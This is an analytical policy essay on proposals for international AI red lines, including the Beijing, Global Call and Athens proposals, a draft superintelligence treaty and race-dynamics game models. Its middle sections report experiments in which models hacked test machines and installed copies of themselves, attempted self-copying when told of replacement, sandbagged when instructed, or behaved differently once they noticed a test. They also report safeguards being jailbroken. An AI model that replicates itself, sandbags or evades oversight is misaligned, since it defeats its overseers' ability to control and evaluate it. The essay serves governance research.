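IDAIS has met three more times, in Venice, Shanghai and London. The Venice proposals, in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines like those from Beijing. The London declaration of 2026 focuses more on preparing for attacks. Its signatories warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They prioritized protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards and improving tests, which manage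 the danger rather than forbid it, perhaps because some of what the Beijing group wanted to prevent had already happened.

### The Global Call

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It had more than 200 signatories at its launch in September 2025, including senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The list has since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Fifteen have won a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, and eleven are former heads of state or ministers. The signatories include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once headed the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

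Signing the appeal requires little of an organisation. Z.ai is a signatory, although in mid-2026 it still had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Transformer predicted at the launch that the appeal would help build a consensus but was unlikely to change policy, largely because of American opposition.

The campaign demands an agreement with strong enforcement by the end of 2026 but endorses no specific red line. It wants scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions, and offers ten examples of what they might choose. This openness helps explain the long list of signatories, since someone who fears autonomous weapons and someone who fears superintelligence can both sign. The signatures therefore show support for having limits rather than for any particular one.

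Some of the examples would be hard to apply. One would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Under this rule, releasing the same model could be illegal one year and legal the next if defenders became quicker. Another would forbid developing any system that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of it. Read strictly, this might rule out every powerful open-weight model, since nobody can shut down all the downloaded copies.

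### The Athens Roundtable and the campaign's workshops

On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines behind closed doors at the Seventh Athens Roundtable, which despite its name met in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) groups their ideas into seven domains:

- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
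- loss of control
- CBRN threats
- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The participants did not fully agree on where to draw the lines within each domain. One idea was that AI could recommend actions to power grid operators but never carry them out. Another was that no AI should decide criminal sentences. For persuasion, they discussed keeping a system off the market if it could shift beliefs, or cause romantic attachment, on a scale that threatened many users' autonomy. They also saw that this would be difficult because people react differently to the same system, the harm often appears late, and it is hard to prove that the AI caused it.

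Proposals on loss of control have included an outright ban on "online learning", in which a system updates its own weights while in use. Online learning is easier to define than power seeking, and an engineer could check a system's design for it. But read literally, the ban would also cover a spam filter that learns from each new message. Drafters will often have to choose between a clear rule that covers too much and a better-targeted rule that is too vague to apply.

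In its first six months, the campaign held six workshops in five countries, in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris. The Athens session was one of them. The organisers say the same six areas came up independently every time. These differ slightly from the Athens domains because they include children's safety as a separate area and leave out critical infrastructure and human rights.

This is only modest evidence of international agreement. The same campaign was involved in all six events, and people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them and have read the same proposals. People can also agree on an area but want different rules. Of two people who name "loss of control", one might want to ban unauthorised copying and the other might want to ban superintelligence.

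### A ban on superintelligence

The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty whose Article I would forbid states to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to try, and would require them to prevent anyone else from doing so on their territory. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, the article would also forbid activities that "materially advance" towards it.

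The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so most of the draft concerns limits on training and research that other states could check.

This table sorts the proposals by their wording, which does not always match their organisers' labels:

| Proposal | Limits on use | Limits on behaviour | Limits on capability |
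|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | None | Seeking undue power; helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Copying or improving itself; damaging cyberattacks; deceiving its overseers |
| *Global Call*, examples | Nuclear launch decisions; killing without human control; mass surveillance; impersonation; exploiting children; mass persuasion | Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Copying or improving itself; disrupting critical infrastructure; resisting shutdown |
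| The Future Society, Athens Roundtable, 2025 | AI-decided criminal sentences; political surveillance; lethal force without human control; unsupervised control of infrastructure | Encouraging self-harm; helping with CBRN weapons; updating its own weights | Superhuman persuasion; hidden communication between systems; generating child sexual abuse material |
| Campaign workshops, 2025–26 | Six areas, no agreed wording | Six areas, no agreed wording | Six areas, no agreed wording |
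| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | None | None | Any system able to destroy humanity |

### What makes a line workable

A workable red line needs a clear definition, a test that outsiders can observe, wide acceptance, and a stated consequence for crossing it. Few of the proposals have all four.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests defining a red line by starting with cases that are definitely acceptable and cases that are definitely not, then using examples to narrow the grey area between them. Power seeking has a large grey area, because an AI agent might rent extra computing power simply to finish its user's task. The essay suggests defining power seeking as any action that leaves the system with a substantially greater ability to achieve its goals in future. But installing a useful program might meet that definition, so the drafters would still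 need a list of special cases.

A clear line also needs its exceptions written down, as a Council of Europe group said in 2021 during early work on legal rules for AI. The group saw two ways of drafting a ban. States could agree on general criteria and translate them into national law, or they could agree on one list of problematic applications. A list will probably need updating sooner than general criteria, but it is easier to check. Each state may also translate general criteria differently, which would bring back the fragmentation that a treaty is supposed to end.

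Observable tests are easiest for limits on use. An inspector would check whether a person must authorise a nuclear launch by looking at procedures and equipment, without having to measure the AI's capabilities. Testing for capabilities requires experiments, such as uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. The Athens participants suggested such studies for manipulation, and AISI has used one in biology, asking people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet.

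If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been one to four, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54%. That is a large effect, but it is unclear whether it counts as the "substantial" increase that the Beijing weapons line forbids, because a protocol on paper is not a weapon and the statement gives no number. A treaty would have to specify the task, the kind of person and the size of the increase.

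Red lines tend to lose support as they become more precise. Almost everyone at a workshop can endorse "no loss of control", but a limit on automated AI research would immediately affect particular companies. The Athens participants noted that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any threshold will look arbitrary to somebody. A red line on CBRN weapons is easier to agree on because states have already banned some of them. Several participants wanted to extend the existing conventions to AI through court rulings instead of negotiating new treaties that might be weaker.

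IDAIS goes further than most proposals on consequences. It would open global markets only to countries whose domestic rules pass an international audit. It would also require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. Tests will often be inconclusive, and this requirement would keep a model off the market in those cases, whereas requiring regulators to prove danger would allow it to be sold.

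### Autonomous replication as a worked example

Autonomous replication is one of the more promising candidates for a red line because it involves identifiable actions and results. A behaviour rule might read:

> An AI system must not start a copy of itself on any computer unless a responsible person has approved that copy.

A capability rule might read:

> Nobody may develop or release an AI system that can set up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help.

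Suppose a cloud company uses an AI system to manage its servers and, with the company's approval, the system starts extra copies of itself at busy times. The system obeys the first rule but probably breaks the second, because it could also start copies without approval.

The rules also need different tests. To test the capability, researchers can tell a model to copy itself and see whether it succeeds. To find a breach of the behaviour rule, they would have to look for copying that nobody requested, because a copy they approved would not break the rule. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying this spontaneously by late 2025, although other researchers have reported attempts in experiments that put models under pressure, for example by telling them they were about to be replaced.

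Even "itself" needs a definition. A model such as Claude runs on its developer's servers and normally has no access to its own weights. Suppose it installed a freely available model on another computer and gave it the same instructions. Under the Beijing wording, this would count only if the new system were at least similarly capable. Covering every case would require including weaker successors, but the rule would then also cover an AI coding assistant that installs a small chatbot.

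Researchers have not settled on one meaning of self-replication either. *SOCK* (2025) proposes a formal definition with five tasks and a single score for replication ability. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can write a self-copying "genome". Five of nine flagship models wrote one whose copies could also copy themselves, but this does not necessarily mean the models could move themselves to another computer. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about whether the same model "can replicate" without either making a mistake.

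### What a clean test can show

Suppose inspectors give a model ten chances to copy itself and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10, which is 5% when p is about 26%. At 95% confidence, the inspectors can therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in ten would still have about a 35% chance of passing.

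After 100 failures the limit falls to about 3%, because 0.97^100 is also roughly 0.05. Dividing three by the number of runs approximates this limit, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a success. Even that may not be enough for a widely used system, because if its copies made a million attempts at a success rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 would succeed.

AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. This is reasonable for tracking trends across many tasks, but it would be weak evidence that a particular model lacks a forbidden ability.

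The calculation above assumes that test runs resemble real use. If a model deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags", whenever it recognises a test, 3,000 clean runs are no better evidence than ten. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models that reasoned about sandbagging without being told to. It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied on what models wrote while working, so it could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing about it.

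### How close current models are

AISI has measured progress towards replication on 11 controlled tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI used simplified versions of these component tasks and says it did not test the whole process from beginning to end. If replication took four stages and a model had a 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time, assuming that the stages were independent and it could not retry. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI concluded that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

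A newer paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), did test the whole process by telling models to break into a computer and set up a working AI model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The best open-weight model, a fairly small one from the Qwen family, succeeded in 33%.

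The targets were deliberately easy, each with one known kind of flaw and no further defences, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models would succeed against a well-protected network. The Qwen models copied their own weights, but the Claude and GPT models installed a copy of a Qwen model, which might not count as self-replication.

The results for OpenAI's models show how much depends on the wording of a rule. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36. Its success rate is 33% excluding refusals, which is the relevant figure for a capability rule, and 15% including them, which is closer to what matters for a rule that requires systems to refuse such instructions. The older GPT-5 failed in all 47 runs that it did not refuse. By the same calculation as before, its true success rate in such runs could be as high as 6%, and its failures gave little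 warning about GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released seven months later.

The simple capability rule above would therefore come too late for some models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download. Governments could exempt existing models, but nobody can recall the copies of those. Or they could set the line higher, for instance at the ability to break into well-defended systems and keep copies running while people try to remove them. That would match the real danger better but leave less time to react, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company in July 2026.

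Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat autonomous replication, an ability the Beijing scientists wanted to prohibit, as enough by itself to trigger stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy at first required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, then downgraded this ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and left it out of the corresponding thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

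### Can dangerous abilities be separated from useful ones?

To copy itself, a model would use ordinary skills such as renting a server, moving large files, installing software and correcting its own errors. The same skills would make it useful to any IT department. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that abilities that could give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals may emerge as a by-product of general progress. A developer who wanted to guarantee their absence would therefore have to remove or suppress them. If so, a capability red line could become a limit on general-purpose AI as a whole.

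One reply is to prohibit a complete task rather than the skills it requires. In 2025, AISI found that models could retrieve the genetic sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to complete the design. A ban on the complete task would have left the retrieval legal. But this gap existed because the models were not yet good enough, not because anybody had separated the safe part from the dangerous one, and better models may close it. The reply is weakest for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in the same way.

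Regulators could instead let systems have the ability but forbid the behaviour. *Demonstrating Restraint* doubts that this would be reliable, because users have often obtained behaviour that developers tried to prevent. AISI's testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined, but one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. Good safeguards can evidently keep out many attackers, but they do not yet justify a promise that a system will never help one, which a red line requires.

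A red line could instead limit what a system can reach. The Athens participants discussed keeping advanced models away from the hardware they run on, and from large financial and cloud services. A model could then keep its skills but would have no money or computers to use them on. The participants warned that a capable model might find a way around the restriction, or persuade a person to act for it. The restriction would also make AI agents less useful to the many people who want them to buy things and run software.

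The OECD essay takes the most uncompromising position, that developers who cannot separate dangerous abilities from useful ones should wait until they can. Nuclear regulators likewise decide how rarely a plant may fail, whether or not anyone yet knows how to build one that meets that standard. The essay's position is consistent, but it is stricter than many supporters of red lines acknowledge. The essay concedes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. If regulators insisted on proof, they would have to stop much of today's frontier AI, whereas the *Global Call* presents red lines as a way to prevent severe risks while safe innovation continues.

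The objection is serious for red lines on cyber capabilities, and for those on replication if the line is drawn at ordinary computing skills, but it hardly affects limits on use. A state can keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions however capable the AI becomes, and writing that rule doesn't require measuring any ability. But such a rule constrains only the people who use AI, so it would not cover a system that copied itself without anyone's instruction.

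## Should limits on AI be binding and international?

Even a well-drafted red line could remain a company policy or a national law rather than become a treaty. A treaty takes years to negotiate and limits each country's freedom of action, so its supporters have to show that weaker arrangements would fail. Their best-known argument is that developers can pressure one another into carelessness even if they would all prefer to be careful.

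### Why careful developers might race

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made an early version of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. A company that spends less on safety can develop AI faster and improve its competitive position, which gives its rivals a reason to spend less too. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

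A game with two developers and invented payoffs shows how it works. Each developer either restrains itself or races, and a higher number is better. A's payoff comes first:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each developer gains by racing whether or not it believes the other's promise.

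Now suppose that a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who races:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If the other developer holds back, racing now earns 2 and restraint earns 3. If the other developer races, racing earns −1 and restraint earns 0. Restraint is therefore the better choice whatever the other developer does, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, because racing without a penalty gains a developer 1 in either case. A penalty of 2 works only if the chance of being caught is more than half, and a legal duty that nobody enforces doesn't change the original payoffs.

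Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks companies already have enough reason to hold back. Thomas (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* that he expects a laboratory that neglects alignment to fall behind, and one whose models cause harm to face significant liability. He points out that Meta delayed its Muse agent to improve security without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, agrees. According to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, he said that "the market forces are already there" and "we don't need any new laws". In terms of the game, both men believe that racing alone is worth much less than 4.

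Markets reward safety only when customers can judge it and are harmed when it is missing. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can assess a complex model, and point out that many victims of an AI accident would not be customers. They think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure together make them bear more of the cost of their failures. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore quite strong for an agent that disobeys the person paying for it, but much weaker for a model that obediently helps its user attack someone else.

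### When assurance would be enough

The result changes if racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a racer might cause a disaster that also ruins the racer. With no penalty, the game is now:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A prefers to do the same, because restraint earns A 3 and racing earns 2. If B races, A prefers to race, because racing earns 1 and restraint earns 0. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what the developers expect of each other. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability p, restraint earns A 3p on average and racing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A should restrain itself if p is more than one half. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and solving it requires assurance that the other developer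 will show restraint, rather than punishment for racing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China face a trust dilemma over superintelligence. They start from what people who want to race assume, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. On those assumptions, a rival might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The developer might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if the developer kept control, the system could give a few people the means to overthrow their own government.

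Their example gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. On the reading that fits their argument, a side gets 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) arrives at the same kind of game after counting the benefits of cooperation and the deterrent effect of each side's response.

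These conclusions depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. Katzke and Futerman also give an example that points the other way. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement would have to bring the 20% below 10% to change their decision, and a declaration alone is unlikely to do that.

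In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interests. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. They vary how bad a catastrophe would be, the gap between the two states, the value of winning and the uncertainty about whether either can succeed. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause without any agreement. If they fear defeat more, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

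In another region, the leader pauses but the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. Assurance doesn't help there, since the lagging state would race even if it were certain the leader would hold back. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing as people take the danger more seriously. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

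*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the most detailed model for companies. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low and slow down out of self-interest if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible.

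Self-interest may still not be enough to make firms slow down. In the model, firms that start level with safety prefer pacing together to racing together when the danger from racing, measured as a constant yearly rate, is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, and α − β is the yearly growth in profits when both firms race. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and profits would grow by 20% a year, the threshold is 0.5 × 20%, or 10% a year, so two firms facing a 9% yearly risk of disaster would still do better racing together. The public might judge differently, because the model includes only lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about the wider losses would slow down more readily.

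Their model also supports openness about what companies have built internally. A firm that can hide its progress until release can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes slowing down harder to sustain. *Governments playing simulated AI races* have faced a similar problem.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which governments tended to focus on competition with China, and laboratories on speed. The best chances of a good outcome came from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and eventually agreeing on treaties with rigorous verification. Role-playing is weak evidence about how real states behave, but it suggests that trust takes time to build.

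Penalties are better suited to companies than to states, for which assurance that others are complying matters more. A government can fine a company enough to change its decision, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. The most plausible design would therefore have states check one another's compliance and punish their own companies. This is still a case for binding rules, but the penalties would come mainly from national law.

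### Harm that crosses borders or cannot be undone

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the essay on the OECD's site, argues that misuse of AI could cause pandemics or financial crises, and that a patchwork of national rules would be ineffective against them. A country can ban a dangerous model at home and still be harmed by one trained abroad.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the scientists most closely associated with such warnings, all signed the Beijing red lines. Roussel and colleagues record that Hinton and Bengio also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably. Bengio and Russell had signed the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month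 pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. All three therefore support firm limits on the most advanced systems, though signing a short statement doesn't settle what a treaty should contain.

A sceptic could answer that countries can address many cross-border harms without a new treaty. Police forces already cooperate against cybercrime, and the EU's rules apply to American companies that sell there. Since very few countries host frontier developers, good laws there might protect everyone. That would be enough if those countries passed such laws and kept them. But other countries would still depend on legislatures in which they have no vote, and a country's market rules offer little protection against a model that its developer uses only internally.

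Irreversible harm is a separate reason to act in advance. The OECD essay argues that fines and prison sentences cannot deter behaviour that leads to a permanent loss of human control. Even for lesser disasters, liability is limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. It can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is $5 billion. If it cared only about money, it would not spend $6 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $50 billion in expected damage.

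The weakness of this argument is that people can imagine an irreversible catastrophe from many technologies. Huang has called predictions that AI could soon destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Supporters of limits can cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These are opinions, and the researchers could be overestimating or underestimating the risk. But they make it hard to dismiss the danger as the worry of a few campaigners.

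Huang's position includes something like a red line. If laboratories could not contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. But he thinks existing law is adequate and companies can simply hold back unsafe products. He and Bengio therefore disagree mainly about how likely uncontrollable AI is and whether current law would stop it in time.

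### Who should decide for everyone?

Some supporters of international limits object to companies making these decisions at all. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI". *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked the countries that develop AI or supply its components to agree on what it should never do. António Guterres also described power moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to a dpa-AFX report on the Bridgetown summit.

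When a company decides how much risk is acceptable, it decides for many people who never agreed to take that risk. Polling by the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute has a stake in the result, but Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates it.

Treaties have problems of legitimacy too, because diplomats negotiate them with little input from most voters and some of the governments involved are not democratic. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An American who distrusts both OpenAI and the UN could reasonably prefer a law passed by Congress. That would address the American's complaint, but Kenyans and Brazilians would still have no say over risks that also affect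 them. Legitimacy is therefore a reason for public rules in general, but for international rules only where countries share the danger.

Competition law gives governments another reason to get involved. Rival companies that agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Amodei has asked for permission under antitrust law to coordinate, but Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, wants people to be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, Thomas reports. Several laboratories already face an antitrust lawsuit over their plans to slow development. Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because a pause could protect companies' profits as well as the public, but it also makes private coordination a risky substitute for public rules.

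### Is the science too unsettled?

A treaty could fix a limit in the wrong place. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that regulators who cannot measure a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient, and that bad regulation can increase danger. If the Beijing line on cyberattacks had been written into a treaty, governments would now have to choose between banning widely used products and ignoring their own law.

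A binding limit need not be permanent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute agreed by NATO members and China, and recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. The cap would not stop progress completely, because better data and algorithms would still improve models trained with the same compute.

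Relaxing a limit is difficult. Companies with money at stake would try to meet the conditions only on paper, while people opposed to AI might try to keep the limit after it had served its purpose. An expert council could decide when to relax it, but governments might reject the council's judgement because they weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently. Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one.

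A limit that a state can withdraw from after four months is closer to a renewable pause than to a permanent red line. Campaigners may dislike this, but major powers are more likely to accept it. The option to withdraw suits limits on capabilities, where the science is changing, but is less necessary for rules on use, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

### Forgone benefits and the American lead

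Limits on AI would also have drawbacks. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, which warned that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute meant the United States stopping alone, so its point about China applies less to an agreement that includes China, but its point about innovation applies either way. Patients would wait longer for any cure that advanced AI could have found, and a broad ban might also deprive defenders of tools against attackers who ignore it.

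Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the eventual technology. Suppose a catastrophe would do as much harm as losing 100 years of AI's benefits. Delaying those benefits by one year would be worthwhile if the year's safety work lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If researchers learned nothing useful in that year, the delay would mostly be a loss. This calculation matters for a ban on superintelligence or a cap on compute, but hardly for a ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches, which would give up very little of AI's benefits.

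The Trump administration's main objection is that limits would make the United States lose its lead. In September 2026, the president said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said it led China by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half. A government that believes AI will decide military and economic power has an obvious reason to keep its lead, particularly if it doubts that its rival would obey the same rules.

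But a long lead also makes restraint less risky. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing is most tempting when the two states are close, and a clear leader can pause when it is well ahead. If the lead is really a year, the United States could keep first place through a joint six-month delay. Finke assumes a lead of only about seven months, which would make a pause riskier for the United States but would also mean that the lead offers less protection than the president suggests.

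Racing is also risky for the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, though it acknowledges that AI's effects on international relations are very hard to predict. The administration doesn't reject every limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although VOA notes that no written statement included this. Such a rule takes away little of the leader's technical advantage, which may be why it was acceptable.

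### Concentrated power and open-weight models

Zuckerberg's other objection is about who would control AI under strict rules. In an August 2026 essay, he argued for distributing AI's power and benefits broadly instead of concentrating them among a few companies, institutions or governments, according to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and safety cases more easily than smaller rivals. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. But Zuckerberg's own company, Meta, would benefit from freedom to develop AI as it likes.

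Open-weight developers cannot recall a published model, so a rule that requires safeguards to keep working could amount to a ban on publishing the weights. Such a ban would hurt researchers who study open-weight models and countries that cannot risk depending on a foreign company's service.

Supporters of limits can reply that a race concentrates power too. Katzke and Futerman expect that a national project to build superintelligence would move fast and in secret, without public input, and would give its controllers enormous power at home. Careful drafting could also reduce the burden on small developers, as the revenue thresholds in American state laws do. But drafting can help open-weight models only to a limited extent. If a model would give many people serious help with biological weapons, a government can't let the public download it and also keep that help from them. Someone who values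 open access highly might accept the added danger, and a treaty would override that choice.

### Waiting for a treaty

Finland and Norway have called for countries to consider a global body that would set binding standards for AI. In response, Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued that society is losing control over the companies that make AI rather than over the technology itself, according to the Swiss financial news site cash.ch. He said a worldwide agreement would take years, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

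The history of autonomous weapons supports his point about delay. UN discussions of them began in 2013, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. In November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the conference gave countries two more years to produce proposals, which need not be binding.

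Spielkamp is right that governments should not wait. Existing law can punish a company whose agents break into somebody else's computers, and a treaty would add little there. But current laws rarely forbid a developer to build a dangerous model, so enforcing them better would not close that gap. International lawyers Harold Hongju Koh and Beatrice Walton (2026) share Spielkamp's urgency but draw the opposite conclusion, arguing in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that industry leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts. Governments can pursue domestic and international measures together, unless negotiations become an excuse for inaction at home.

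Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known advocates of resilience. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they doubt that governments can keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it for long, and warn that trying would concentrate power and leave society fragile. They would rather strengthen defences that work no matter who has the technology. For example, a hospital can patch its software and keep backups, which protects it against human attackers as well as AI.

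A major advantage of resilience is that it needs no agreement with a rival, but defences take time to build and may not work against a harm from which nobody can recover. Limits and resilience are also more compatible than their supporters sometimes imply. Finke counts society's resilience among the kinds of progress that could justify relaxing a limit, and a temporary limit could give hospitals, banks and power companies time to prepare.

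### Alternatives compared

Five alternatives fall between voluntary promises and a complete treaty of fixed bans. The table rates them on the same points, assuming that governments carry them out reasonably well:

| | Reaches developers abroad | Acts before harm occurs | Makes racing costly | Speed | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging national laws | If they sell or operate there | Yes | Yes, with large enough penalties | A year or more per country | Each legislature must act |
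| Liability | If a court can enforce its judgment | Only by deterrence | Up to what a company can pay | Partly available now | Courts adapt case by case |
| Technical standards | If buyers or laws require them | Yes, through testing | Not alone | Moderate | Fairly easy |
| Agreement among a few states | If they are in member states | Yes | Yes, through members' laws | Possibly quick, if the leaders agree | A few governments must agree |
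| Framework treaty with later limits | In member states | Once members add limits | Only after that | Slow to take effect | Members can add or change limits |

National laws are the most practical place to start. Countries can pass them without waiting for one another, and the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois show that legislators can converge without a treaty. But each country can weaken its law to attract investment or help its companies in a race. Askell and colleagues feared that companies would relocate to avoid strict rules. That risk is smaller when a law covers every model sold in the country.

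Liability works best for ordinary accidents with an identifiable victim and a company rich enough to pay. Lawmakers could extend it somewhat by requiring insurance, but insurers also have limited funds. Technical standards would give regulators common tests, without which "substantial help" with a weapon might mean different things in different countries. Governments would still have to decide how much help is too much, because that is a political choice.

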